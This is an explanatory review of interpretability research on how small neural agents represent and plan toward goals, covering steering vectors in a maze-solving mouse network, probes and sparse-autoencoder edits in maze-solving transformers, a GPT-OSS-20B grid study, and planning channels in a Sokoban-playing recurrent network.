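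Subtracting the vector has little effect, which fits the same account. Another reader suggested that adding the vector creates the illusion of a path, and that subtracting it does little because there was no path to remove. A third reader replied that if the vector acted directly on a pull toward the top right, subtracting it should weaken that pull whether or not there was a path. It doesn't do much, so the edited layer probably holds something closer to the layout of the corridors than to the pull itself. The third reader suggested repeating the edit at a later layer, where the pull might be easier to isolate.

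The vector can also work outside its own maze. The one from seed 0 sent the mouse to the top-right corner in seed 2, and in seed 28 it made the mouse go up and then right without quite reaching the corner. A vector from the 3 by 3 maze with seed 1 instead drew the mouse toward the center of the much larger maze with seed 60, and the mouse navigated there competently. This is probably because a small maze sits in the middle of the padded picture, so its top-right corner lies near the center of a large maze. The vector seems to mark a place in the picture, much as the cheese vector does, rather than the general idea of "top right".

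### Combining the two vectors

Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector in the same forward pass makes the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the corner. Mini and colleagues were surprised that the vectors didn't interfere with each other, though in the appendix they claim only that the vectors "sometimes" don't.

This too is less surprising than it looks, because the two vectors change different activations if the cheese is far enough from the corner. The later layers then receive roughly what they would receive for an ordinary maze with an extra corridor and no cheese. Turner says it is a mystery why adding activations from one run to another doesn't wreck the network's computations. The similarity to an ordinary maze probably explains much of this for edits of normal strength. It doesn't explain why the mouse still behaves reasonably with ten times the top-right vector,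 because no maze would produce those activations.

A reader proposed a way to measure how well the effects combine. Let *D*(*s*, *t*) be the change in the network's output when one adds *s* times the cheese vector and *t* times the top-right vector. If the effects simply add up, then

*D*(*s*, *t*) = *D*(*s*, 0) + *D*(0, *t*)

The published example covers only *s* = −1 and *t* = 1. The equation could easily fail at other strengths, because each vector works with one sign and has almost no effect with the other.

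### Belief or motive?

A reader of the first post had raised the same question, asking whether channel 55 was part of the mouse's motivation. Turner defines motivation broadly enough that blinding the mouse to the cheese changes its motivation, so the disagreement is partly about what the word means.

But the two descriptions imply different behavior. A mouse that has lost interest in cheese should ignore it everywhere, while one that can't detect cheese at one location should still go for a second piece somewhere else. Results from moving vectors between mazes favor the second description, although nobody reports trying the edit in a maze with two pieces of cheese.

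Grietzer replied that different channels encourage going to the cheese under slightly different conditions. That is a reason to think that the network's response to cheese has several parts, but not that the cheese vector acts on those parts. The vector covers all 128 channels, so subtracting it removes information about the cheese from every later computation, however many there are.

I would therefore describe the cheese vector mainly as an edit to what the network detects.

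 The same goes for the top-right vector, which mostly has the effect of an extra corridor.

The reader who raised the objection accepted that changing a belief about the cheese's location can redirect the mouse, but doubted that changing one belief would reliably produce a chosen kind of behavior, such as "pet all the cats in the environment," in a more capable agent that makes sufficiently complicated plans. The mouse is an easy case because its goal is a place, so a false belief about where the cheese is determines where the mouse should go. No single false location would make an agent pet every cat. One would have to find false beliefs that made petting cats the best way to achieve what the agent already wants, and that gets harder as its plans get more complicated. The reader thought that some agents might have other parts, such as a stored utility function, that do allow this kind of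 control.

Turner agreed, and added that redirecting the search process of a very capable AI probably isn't practical. Turner mainly valued the work as a way to learn how training builds motivations, so that researchers can design training that produces the ones they want. That aim is reasonable, but edits that mostly change how the maze appears to the mouse don't advance it very far, because they show which features of the maze matter to the mouse and much less about how the network weighs them.

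### Where does the subtraction stop working?

In a comment on the first post, collected in *All of Linda Linsefors's Comments + Replies*, Linda Linsefors proposed repeating the subtraction at different layers. Subtracting at the pixel level just erases the cheese from the picture. Linsefors expected a similar result at later layers, as long as those layers are mostly decoding the picture. If the subtraction stops working at some layer, the agent should have started planning its moves by then.

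Turner had already done a rough version of this. The team subtracted the cheese vector at every available layer and picked the one that seemed interesting. Turner later recalled that no other layer had given good results, but hadn't checked recently.

The failures at earlier layers are hard to reconcile with how the network works. The mouse and the cheese have fewer activations in common there, so the subtraction should come even closer to erasing the cheese. Residual blocks may explain some of the failures. If the vector is subtracted partway through a block, the block still adds back its original input, which contains the cheese. But this can't explain a failure at the output of the first large block, because everything that later layers receive passes through it. Either Turner's recollection is wrong or something else went wrong at those layers, and the test would be easy to rerun.

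A failure at the later layers wouldn't necessarily mean the network is planning. The vector is computed with the mouse at its starting square, so it stops working at any layer where the cheese's effect depends heavily on the mouse's position. That must happen by the last convolutional layer, where the "go up" channel from *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* is active around the mouse. A cheese vector from that layer would contain the direction signal for the starting square, and subtracting it would leave the signal at the mouse's current position largely intact.

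A search for a route would cause this failure, but so would a simple rule that compares the two positions and moves toward the cheese. The test can therefore locate where the network combines the positions of mouse and cheese. Finding planning would also require checking whether the result takes into account the walls between them.

### From mazes to language models

Mini and colleagues suspected that the cheese vector might work only in settings with one obvious feature that affects decisions. They also proposed the much bolder "algebraic value-editing conjecture", that such simple arithmetic on activations can deeply change many safety-relevant properties of a model without retraining. For example, one could record a language model's activations on prompts that lead to nice and not-nice replies, take the difference, and add this "niceness vector" whenever the model runs.

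Turner also hoped that such vectors would combine. If each of *n* vectors can be added strongly or weakly, subtracted strongly or weakly, or left out, there are 5ⁿ settings, which is nearly ten million for ten vectors. But the maze is weak evidence that vectors combine in general, because the cheese and the corner are usually in different parts of the picture, so their vectors hardly overlap. Vectors for niceness and honesty would probably change many of the same activations, since those traits have no separate places in a sentence.

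Early in the project, Turner gave a 60% chance that the method could quickly remove or change a language model's values. He lowered this to 35% when other vectors failed in the maze, then raised it to 65% after further results and related work. Before the team published anything on language models, three readers put the chance that the method would work for at least one property at 85%, 90% and 95%. They were much less confident about truth-telling, at 50%, 10% and 25%. The first reader explained that a vector could easily make a model less truthful, but that making it less likely to write fiction or describe conspiracy theories wouldn't necessarily make it truthful elsewhere.

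Turner and several colleagues then applied the method to GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019. In the example they use to explain it, they record the activations that the word "wedding" produces partway through the model and add them to the activations for the sentence "I love dogs". The main difference from the maze is that the vector can come from a completely different text.

After Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model altered by a broadly similar method to dwell on the Golden Gate Bridge, Turner claimed credit for recognizing early that such methods were important. The prediction looks good, at least in its weaker form, since researchers now routinely steer language models this way. But Turner was wrong to write that it came well before anyone had used steering vectors in language models. The maze paper itself cites May 2022 work by Subramani and colleagues that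 extracted steering vectors from language models.

### How reliable are steering vectors?

A steering vector moves activations in a straight line, but the model may not store the relevant information along a straight line. *Manifold steering*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that this mismatch is common. It demonstrates steering a Llama language model both along a straight line and around a circle that the model's activations form.

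Suppose a model stores the days of the week as points around a circle with a radius of 1. A straight line from (1, 0) to the opposite point, (−1, 0), passes through (0, 0), which is equally far from every day and represents none of them. The model's behavior there is hard to predict. Moving around the circle instead passes through the days in between. In the maze, subtracting the cheese vector works well partly because it results in activations that a real maze could produce. Adding or subtracting a vector for a more abstract property may result in activations that no real input would produce.

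*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, the study of the key-collecting game Heist, is the closest later test in a trained agent. It found that steering toward and away from particular objects, as Mini and colleagues had done, was far less effective than the cruder edit of adding the same number to every activation in a layer.

The study used a maze with no locks and four arms, each holding a key or the gem. The unedited agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time, as it had to in training. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer made it go for the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key, but only 52% of the time. The agent still usually reached some object, although it more often collected nothing when the offsets were extreme.

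In this network, some channels have strongly negative values in the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and the values rise toward zero as it collects each object. Adding a positive number to all the activations therefore imitates a later stage of the game. The agent may go for the green key because its activations resemble those it has after collecting the blue one, rather than because it now prefers green. The study suggests much the same mechanism, but notes that the edit may not work through the pathway the network normally uses to choose a target.

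A more local edit was more reliable. When the researchers set activations to zero in three arms of the maze, the agent always went to the fourth. When they shuffled the objects between arms, it still avoided the edited regions, and changing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough. So this edit, like the edits to the cheese, acts on places.

The uniform offsets are harder to use because one can't predict which value will select which object, so steering the agent requires trying many values in each layer. In the last convolutional layer, selecting the red key required a large negative offset. In the second layer, an offset of +0.30 sent the agent to the red key 75% of the time, and at +0.40 visits to the gem jumped to 12%. The gem was easiest to select from the first layer (50%) and almost impossible to select from the last (3%).

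## Do transformers that solve mazes build an internal map, and can it be edited?

Adding the top-right vector makes the mouse act roughly as if the maze had an extra corridor. But nobody has worked out how the mouse's network represents corridors, so researchers can't remove a particular one. They have come closer to doing this in small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, trained to solve mazes written as text.

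### A maze written as text

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary, and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. It keeps a vector, or list of activations, for each position in the sequence, and every layer adds something to these vectors. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head gives every earlier position a weight that depends on the vectors at both positions, then copies a mixture of information from the positions with the largest weights. The rest of the layer works on each position separately.

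For Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, each square of the maze is a token. The text first lists all pairs of connected squares in random order, then gives the start, the target and the shortest path between them. A 2 by 2 maze might look like this:

| Part of the text | Content |
|---|---|
| Connections | (1,1) to (1,0); (0,0) to (0,1); (0,1) to (1,1); |
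| Start | (0,0) |
| Target | (1,0) |
| Path | (0,0) (0,1) (1,1) (1,0) |

The squares (0,0) and (1,0) are neighbors, but the list doesn't contain that pair, so there is a wall between them. During training, the network learns to predict each token of the path from everything before it. In a test, it receives the text up to the marker that starts the path, then writes the rest one square at a time, and it can write a move that goes through a wall.

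The mouse's network receives a picture, in which neighboring squares are next to each other, whereas the transformer has to learn that (0,1) is next to (0,2). The transformer also learns from examples of correct paths rather than from rewards. Its target is part of the input and changes from maze to maze, so it can't rely on a habit like going to the top right.

### Reading the maze from one token

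Ivanitskiy and colleagues focused on two networks. The smaller, "hallway", has 1.2 million parameters and six layers, and was trained on corridors without forks. The larger, "jirpy", has 9.6 million parameters and twelve layers, and was trained on mazes with forks. They tested both on new 6 by 6 mazes with forks.

| Result | hallway | jirpy |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 94.5% | 99.2% |
| Never went through a wall | 37.5% | 84.0% |
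| Wrote exactly the shortest path | 24.2% | 82.4% |

Even jirpy reached the target by going through a wall in at least 15% of these mazes. Both networks learned to end paths at the target more reliably than they learned not to cross walls.

The researchers trained linear probes to find out whether the networks represent the maze. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. Each probe was trained to predict whether there was a wall on one side of one square, using only the activations at the marker that opens the path.

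The prompt lists all the connections, so finding them somewhere in the network would be unsurprising. But if probes can read them all from one token, the attention heads must have gathered them there. In the best networks, including jirpy, the probes were more than 90% accurate, usually when reading the activations after the second layer. For comparison, always guessing "open" inside the maze and "wall" around the edge would be right about 65% of the time, since a loop-free 6 by 6 maze has 35 of the 60 possible connections between neighboring squares.

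According to *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, the published workshop version of the study, jirpy's map became readable at about the same time as its performance on new mazes rose sharply. This suggests that the map helps, but the two improvements might have a common cause. Probes couldn't read a map from some other networks that also did well, but the very best networks all had a readable map.

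No clear map appeared in the hallway model, but one of its attention heads consistently attends to squares directly connected to the current square. To follow a corridor, a network only has to look up the current square in the list of connections at each step, so it doesn't need to gather the whole maze in one place.

A probe may also fail because the researchers chose the wrong thing to look for. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer to solve Sudoku, where every row, column and 3 by 3 box must contain each digit once. Probes for the digit in a given cell were right only about 80% of the time, but probes for whether a row, column or box already contained a given digit were perfect in the middle layers. The network's activations were organized around this second kind of fact, which the rules of Sudoku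 depend on.

Reading a fact from a network doesn't show that the network uses it, so Kniazev and Fijalkow also edited the activations to indicate that the digit the network was about to write was already in the relevant row, column and box. This changed the network's top prediction in 99% of cases.

### Letting the network suggest the features

Earlier attempts to change a maze-solving transformer's path using directions found by probes had failed. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) therefore used sparse autoencoders, which find patterns in a network's activations without anyone specifying them in advance.

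A network may represent more facts than a layer has activations, with each fact corresponding to a combination of activations. Suppose a layer has two activations, and three facts correspond to the combinations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activations (2, 2) could then mean either that the first two facts hold or that only the third does. If each input usually involves few facts, the third alone is the better guess.

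A sparse autoencoder is a small network that makes this guess. In this study, each one turns the 512 activations at a position into 2,048 numbers, called features, and then reconstructs the activations from them. Training penalizes active features as well as reconstruction errors, so most features are zero at any given position, with typically 20 to 30 active. When Spies and colleagues replaced the original activations with the reconstructed ones, the transformers behaved as before, so the features captured the information that mattered for the transformers' behavior.

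The experiments used two six-layer transformers, nicknamed Stan and Terry. Stan has 19.2 million parameters and solved 96.6% of its test mazes, while Terry has 19.0 million and solved 94.3%. They differ mainly in how they track token order. Stan learned a separate vector for each position in the text, and Terry uses the distances between tokens.

Each connection in the list is four tokens: a square, a connecting symbol, the other square and a semicolon. In the first layer, three of Stan's eight attention heads and all four of Terry's attend from each semicolon to the two connected squares, one and three tokens earlier. The heads copy information about both squares into the semicolon's vector, which then represents the connection.

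Stan's three heads divide this work by the color each square would have if the maze were a chessboard. One head mostly handles squares of one color, and the other two mostly handle squares of the other color. Neighboring squares always have different colors, so together the heads cover both ends of every connection.

The sparse autoencoders found features for the same connections. Spies and colleagues matched features to connections by training decision trees, which use a few yes-or-no tests on the features to predict whether a semicolon belongs to a given connection. Identifying a connection took one feature in Terry and two in Stan, one active for connections in general and one for the specific connection. This difference may explain why editing with probes had failed, since an edit along a probe's single direction would change both of Stan's features at once.

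In Stan, the specific features also closely matched the three heads' outputs. When the researchers replaced a head's output at a semicolon with its average over mazes without that connection, the matching feature changed. Because the two methods start from different evidence, their agreement makes it unlikely that the map is an artifact of either one. Each head's contribution is harder to identify in Terry.

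### Adding and removing a connection

To add a connection to the maze, Spies and colleagues run the first layer and convert the activations at the semicolons into features. They set the feature for the new connection to the highest value they had observed for it, turn the features back into activations and run the remaining layers. To remove a connection, they set its feature to zero. An edit succeeds if the transformer then writes the right path for the altered maze, which is a much stricter test than checking whether its next move changes. They tried each edit on 200 examples.

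In Stan, adding a connection worked in 35% of cases, and removing one never worked. But the failed removals are little evidence about Stan's map. Removing a connection from a loop-free maze cuts the maze in two, so the test has to start with a maze that has one extra connection. Stan can't solve such mazes even without an edit, because their connection lists are longer than those it trained on.

Terry handles longer lists better, and adding connections worked better than removing them in Terry too. Spies and colleagues conclude that features are easier to activate than to suppress, perhaps because the transformer relies more on signs that a connection exists than on the absence of such signs. This conclusion rests mostly on Terry, because Stan's removals were uninformative.

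The asymmetry could also come from the text. After an edit removes a connection, the two squares are still next to each other in the list, so later layers could pair them up again. An added connection doesn't contradict anything in the text, because the list shows a wall only by leaving out the pair. Editing the vectors of the two squares as well as the semicolon's would help distinguish these explanations.

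Stan often takes a new connection into account when researchers add it to the activations, which is surprising because Stan fails when an extra connection makes the list in the text too long. Editing the activations leaves the text the same length, so Stan's map can hold more connections than it ever did in training, and the failure comes from how Stan handles positions in the text. The edit also switches on the added feature at every semicolon, which no real list would do. The strength still matters, because setting every added feature to 10 mostly worked less well than setting each one to its own observed maximum.

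### Having a map and searching it

Spies and colleagues edited connections in the network's map of the maze but not the target, and they didn't identify a search procedure. The map is complete after the first of six layers, and it is unknown what the other five do with it. Retargeting had been part of the plan. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* (2023), by tilmanr, rusheb and colleagues, listed editing the network's representation of its goal as an exciting experiment for the long run, and a later poster, *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, still listed it as a next step.

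One can redirect such a transformer by writing a different target in the prompt. It is an open question whether changing the target only in the activations would also redirect it, as changing one activation often does for the mouse.

A network could use the same map for a general search or a heuristic, much as a driver with a road map can compare whole routes or just take whichever road heads toward the destination. Researchers have worked out how some other small transformers choose their routes, and the methods vary a lot.

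*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a transformer that finds paths from the root of a tree to a goal at the end of a branch. It has six layers and 1.2 million parameters, and it solved 99.7% of new trees with 16 nodes. The network works backward from the goal. For example, if A leads to B and C, B leads to D, and the goal is D, one layer finds that D comes after B, and the next finds that B comes after A. When the path has reached A, the network outputs B as the next step.

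Six layers can trace back five steps this way. For longer paths, the network also traces back from other nodes at the same time and joins the pieces. If that isn't enough, it uses a heuristic that favors next nodes that aren't dead ends. Brinkmann and colleagues tested the explanation for paths of up to five steps. They replaced each attention head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant distance from the goal, and performance stayed almost the same.

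This procedure finds a route and takes the goal as an input, but the task is easy because every node in the tree has only one node leading to it, so tracing back from the goal never involves a choice. In a maze, the list doesn't show which neighbor of the target lies on the way to the start.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes a more general method used by small transformers that find paths through networks of one-way connections. For each node, the transformer stores a set of other nodes reachable from it. If C is reachable from A, and E from C, the next layer can add E to A's set. Each layer can roughly double the distance covered.

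Whether a transformer learns this depends heavily on the training examples. Simple random examples usually required looking only one or two steps ahead, and transformers trained on them did badly when they had to look further. Transformers trained on examples designed to make shortcuts useless performed nearly perfectly. Larger networks of connections were harder to learn, and making the transformer bigger didn't help. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves something similar for a simplified transformer that judges whether two nodes are connected. It learns an exact method from examples small enough for its number of layers to handle, but larger examples teach it to rely on how many connections each node has.

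A transformer can also find short paths without tracing possible routes. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to find shortest paths in graphs of up to ten nodes, and it was right 99.4% of the time. Its first layer gives each connection a vector, so that connections close to each other in the graph tend to have similar vectors. The second layer compares the connections at the current node with those at the target and follows the one that seems closest to the target. Cohen and colleagues also wrote this rule as a separate program, which was right 99.3% of the time.

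That rule is a goal-conditioned heuristic because it compares estimated distances rather than routes, yet it accepts any target and nearly always finds a shortest path. A network may therefore navigate well without searching internally. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) likewise tested a transformer that navigates grid worlds and found no sign that it plans a path from its current position to the goal.

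It is unclear which of these methods, if any, Stan and Terry use. An example maze in the 2023 plan is only 6 by 6 squares, but its path takes 23 moves. Five layers would cover only five moves if each advanced by one square, but could cover 32 if each doubled the distance. Estimating distances from the map might also work. All three methods depend on the connections, so the successful edits to the map don't distinguish between them.

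Mazes with loops might show whether the network looks for the shortest route. In a loop-free maze, the only route is also the shortest, so training never requires the network to compare routes. In a comment on the plan, a reader named megasilverfist expected networks trained this way to generalize worse to finding the shortest route than to finding any route. An added connection creates a loop, and Stan's successes suggest that it sometimes prefers the shorter route. It would be useful to know how its success rate depends on how much shorter the new route is.

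### A language model in a grid

Stan and Terry were trained only on mazes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues looked for a map in GPT-OSS-20B, a general-purpose language model. This is the model whose moves in a grid didn't change when they edited a single layer. It reasoned in writing before each move. On average, 97% of its moves were optimal in 7 by 7 grids and 79% in 15 by 15 grids.

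The researchers trained probes to tell whether a given square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Linear probes were right for only 39% of squares in 11 by 11 grids. A small neural network used as a probe reached about 76%, so the information seems to be there, but in a more complicated form than a linear probe can read. But the probes often placed the agent or the goal on several neighboring squares and missed many walls. Still, even in the largest grids, their best guess for either position was on average less than two squares off.

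Arghal and colleagues then checked whether the model's moves were right on this decoded map. About 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the map, which suggests that some mistakes come from the model representing the grid incorrectly. But a wrong move can also look right on a slightly wrong map by chance, because two of the four moves in an open grid often lead toward the goal. Overall, the moves were right more often in the real grid (about 87%) than on the map (about 82%), so the model must have had information that the probes missed.

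A probe could also partly read short plans from the model's activations. Using activations from before the model began to reason, it predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time, and all of the next five moves about 7% of the time. Using activations from after the reasoning, it predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, but was worse at predicting five or more moves. Accuracy in reading the map also fell, from 75% to 60%. The activations apparently shift from describing the grid to preparing the next move.

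Random guessing would get five moves in a row right only 0.1% of the time. This is a weak baseline, because a probe could beat it just by learning that real paths often run straight and rarely turn back.

The single-layer edits replaced activations from one 7 by 7 grid with those from another, chosen so that no move was optimal in both. These edits failed at all three layers tested, but replacing activations at all layers at once always changed the move when done for either the grid or the token just before the answer. In a control where the same move was optimal in both grids, the model's move stayed the same in all 144 runs, so the replacement didn't simply disrupt the model.

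Arghal and colleagues suggest that information about the grid is spread across layers, so a probe can read it from one layer, but editing that layer leaves the information in the other layers intact. The success of editing all layers is weaker evidence for this than it seems. That edit replaces every layer's activations for the grid with those from the other grid just before the answer, so the rest of the model can only respond to the other grid, which is close to replacing the answer itself.

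The mouse's network is easier to redirect partly because its later layers receive information about the maze only through the edited layer. In a transformer, every layer can use information from every earlier position, and editing one token doesn't remove information already copied to another. Spies and colleagues avoided much of this problem by editing right after the first layer, before later layers had used the map.

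The earliest layer Arghal and colleagues tested was layer 7. Replacing the whole grid at the input would be the same as showing the model the other grid, which does change its move. Replacing it at layer 7 has no effect, so earlier layers must already have copied the necessary grid information to other tokens. Repeating the experiment at each of the first few layers would show where this copying happens and whether an early enough single-layer edit can redirect the model.

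## What does planning look like inside agents that play Sokoban?

Spies and colleagues could read and edit a transformer's map of a maze, but they couldn't explain how the network uses the map to find a route. Researchers know more about networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked target squares. They can watch a route form inside such a network, change it, and see the agent follow the changed route.

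### The game and the network

A standard level has an 8 by 8 playing area with walls, four boxes and four targets. The agent pushes a box by walking into it and can never pull one, so a box pushed into a corner without a target stays there and the level becomes unsolvable. In the mazes, by contrast, the mouse can recover from a wrong turn by walking back.

The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, is the most studied network on this game. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a version with 1.29 million parameters, a little over a third as many as the mouse's network. Its reward was 10 for finishing a level, 1 for each box placed on a target, −1 for each box pushed off a target and −0.1 for each step. The network has no built-in game simulator or planning algorithm.

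Like the mouse's network, the DRC is convolutional, but its maps never shrink, so each activation corresponds to a single square of the board. It also has a memory, because each of its three main layers keeps 32 channels of activations from one move to the next. The network runs these layers three times before every move, and each run is called a tick. That makes nine layers of computation per move, and the computation for the next move can continue from where it stopped. The mouse's network has no memory, so it always produces the same probabilities for the same picture.

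### More time before the first move

Researchers can give the DRC extra computation by holding the agent still and feeding it the same picture again. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues report that six such "thinking steps" at the start of a level raise the solve rate by 4.7%. A later paper by an overlapping team gives the same figure for ten steps. The extra time mainly prevents early mistakes. In levels that the agent solved only with six thinking steps, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

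In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) built levels with one box and its target at the end of a corridor, and another target at the entrance with a box right beside it. Pushing that box onto the nearby target brings an immediate reward but permanently blocks the corridor. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without thinking steps. To reach the same success rate, it needed two thinking steps for a corridor of 10 squares and three for 14. We would expect this if information about the far end travels along the corridor a few squares at a time.

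The agent also sometimes walks in a loop without touching any box, mostly in the first few steps, despite a penalty of 0.1 for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that training encourages these loops because they give the network time to compute before a push that can't be undone. Holding the agent still for six steps before its first move removed about 75% of the early loops. When the researchers replaced each loop with the same number of steps standing still, the agent then took the same path as it had after the loop for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. So most of the loops seem to give the network extra time to compute.

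All this evidence is behavioral. A network could also benefit from extra time by improving its guess with each repetition, without representing a sequence of future moves.

### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network stores its plan square by square. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if any. Each probe was given only the 32 activations at that square in one layer. They scored the probes with F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect predictions. In the second layer, the score was about 0.92 for each direction. Probes given the picture instead scored only about 0.4, even when given the eight surrounding squares as well.

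Probes for the agent's own path did somewhat worse. Probes for the agent's move a given number of steps later did only slightly better than the same probes applied to the picture. The plan therefore looks more like a set of directions tied to squares on the board than a list of moves. A similar probe in the 2024 study predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened, so the plan can extend far ahead.

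Decoding these arrows after every tick shows the plan forming. Several routes often grow at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets, until they meet. Some routes change before the agent acts on them. In one level, the decoded plan first sent a box through a short corridor. Pushing the box that way would have cut the agent off from another box, and over the next ticks a longer route replaced the short one. In other levels, the plan initially sent two boxes to the same target and later sent one to a different target.

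### Changing the plan

To test whether the arrows guide the agent, Bush and colleagues edited them in 400 levels, each with a short and a long route to the same result. Half of the levels offered the two routes to the agent itself, and the other half offered them for a box it had to push. At every step, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route and added an arrow at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route. As a control, they used random directions of similar size.

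| Edited layer | Agent walks the long way | Same edit, random directions | Box goes the long way | Same edit, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits varied widely between sets of directions, so the control is rough, but the real edits clearly did better. The researchers drew only one arrow on the long route. The network supplied the rest, and the plan decoded afterward showed the new route. This is better evidence of planning than a changed next move, which an edit can produce just by pushing the output in one direction.

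However, the levels were handmade and simple. Taufeeque and colleagues tried similar edits at ordinary moments in hard levels and counted how often the agent's next action changed as intended. Editing the direction of a box worked 49.3% of the time. Because the agent often didn't make a push that would obviously trap a box, the researchers also used a more lenient measure, which counted a success if at least one of the three alternative directions worked. By that measure, the edits worked 82.5% of the time. Edits to the agent's own direction worked only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% by the lenient measure. In most cases, once the researchers stopped editing, the network formed a better plan and followed that instead.

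### The channels that hold a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) showed that the DRC's plans can be read without probes. They inspected all 96 channels of its memory and found that 59 hold parts of routes. One channel, for example, is active on squares from which a box will be pushed right. The mouse's network also has channels for directions, but its "go up" signal appears only around the mouse, whereas the DRC's channels also mark squares that the agent or a box will reach much later.

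Some of the channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover steps 10 to 50. This division matters when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the second push until the first has happened, and then the signal moves to a short-term channel.

The researchers erased what the 59 route channels had carried over from earlier moves and recomputed their values from only the previous picture. This lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen route channels lowered it by 41.3%. So the network relies on the route channels to carry its plan from one move to the next.

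Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the channels directly and used the earlier study's lenient count. Edits to the box channels changed the agent's action as intended in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than with the probe. Edits to the agent channels worked in 53.2% of cases, partly because these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Edits to four channels that pass the chosen move to the output worked most often, in 99.7% of cases, but this result is weak evidence about how the network plans because it has already chosen its move by then.

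### Building a route square by square

Each channel stands for a direction, so the weights between channels show how a route grows. When the "right" channel is active at a square, one small filter, or kernel, passes some of that activation to the next square on the right, which extends the route forward. Another passes it to the left, which extends a route backward from a target. Weaker kernels pass activation between directions, such as from "right" to "down", which lets a route turn. Because these kernels are weaker, routes tend to go straight until negative values from walls, targets or boxes stop them.

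The 2025 paper shows a level with two equally good routes from a box to a target. A simplified version has a 3 by 3 block of squares with a wall in the middle and open floor around it. The box is in the top left corner of the block and the target is in the bottom right. The table lists the direction in which the network plans to push the box from each square.

| Square | At the start | After the routes grow | After the competition |
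|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (box) | down, right | down, right | down |
| Middle left | none | down | down |
| Bottom left | none | right | right |
| Bottom middle | right | right | right |
| Top middle | none | right | none |
| Top right | none | down | none |
| Middle right | down | down | none |

At the start, the box causes the network to activate "down" and "right" on the box's square, and the target causes it to activate the last push of each route. The kernels then extend both routes from both ends until they are complete. The box can take only one route, and at each square the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another, so a small difference in activation quickly grows. In the published example, "down" reinforces itself slightly more than "right", which breaks the tie on the second move. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right"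 channels in a similar level, both routes stayed active.

Routes that lead nowhere disappear by a related process. When a route runs into a wall, the negative activation there spreads back along the route through the same kernels. This weakens the route as far back as an earlier fork, where another direction can take over. To test this, the researchers found squares where a planned route had abruptly weakened next to a negative activation, and made that activation positive. This prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. They think the short-term figure is lower because negative values in those channels also serve other purposes, including the competition between directions.

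The same team found similar kernels in four more networks trained from different random seeds. On boards much larger than the training levels, routes faded after 10 to 15 squares. Strengthening the weights that maintain and extend routes let the agent solve a 40 by 40 level, which suggests that the procedure itself doesn't depend on the size of the board. The account doesn't explain what determines when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan.

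### Agreement on planning, disagreement on search

All three papers conclude that the network forms a plan and acts on it, but they disagree about whether it finds the plan by searching. Bush and colleagues describe the process as resembling a search from both ends that evaluates routes as it goes. The 2024 paper concludes, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. Its probes found no such value, and extra thinking time didn't help more in levels where A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine more positions.

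The 2025 paper partly answers this objection because it found competing routes active at the same time and a mechanism that chooses between them. But the choice depends on more than the quality of the routes. In one test, the researchers preset the network's memory with two unfinished routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both routes lacked their last two squares, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one lacked two, it chose the shorter one. In normal play, the network usually chooses short routes because they tend to connect first.

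The 2025 paper nevertheless calls the DRC a mesa-optimizer, the term Hubinger and colleagues use for a trained system that is itself an optimizer. The evidence of internal planning is strong, but it is less clear that the network also has an internal objective. The paper argues that it does by comparing the route activations to a learned value function, yet these activations don't record a route's length, even though training penalized the agent for every step.

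### Can the planner serve another goal?

In one sense, the DRC already handles new goals, because every level puts the targets in different places. When Bush and colleagues gave it levels with five or six boxes and targets instead of four, or levels without an agent, the decoded plans still connected boxes to targets. The network found another route when a wall appeared across the planned one, but it sometimes kept the old route when removing a wall opened a shortcut.

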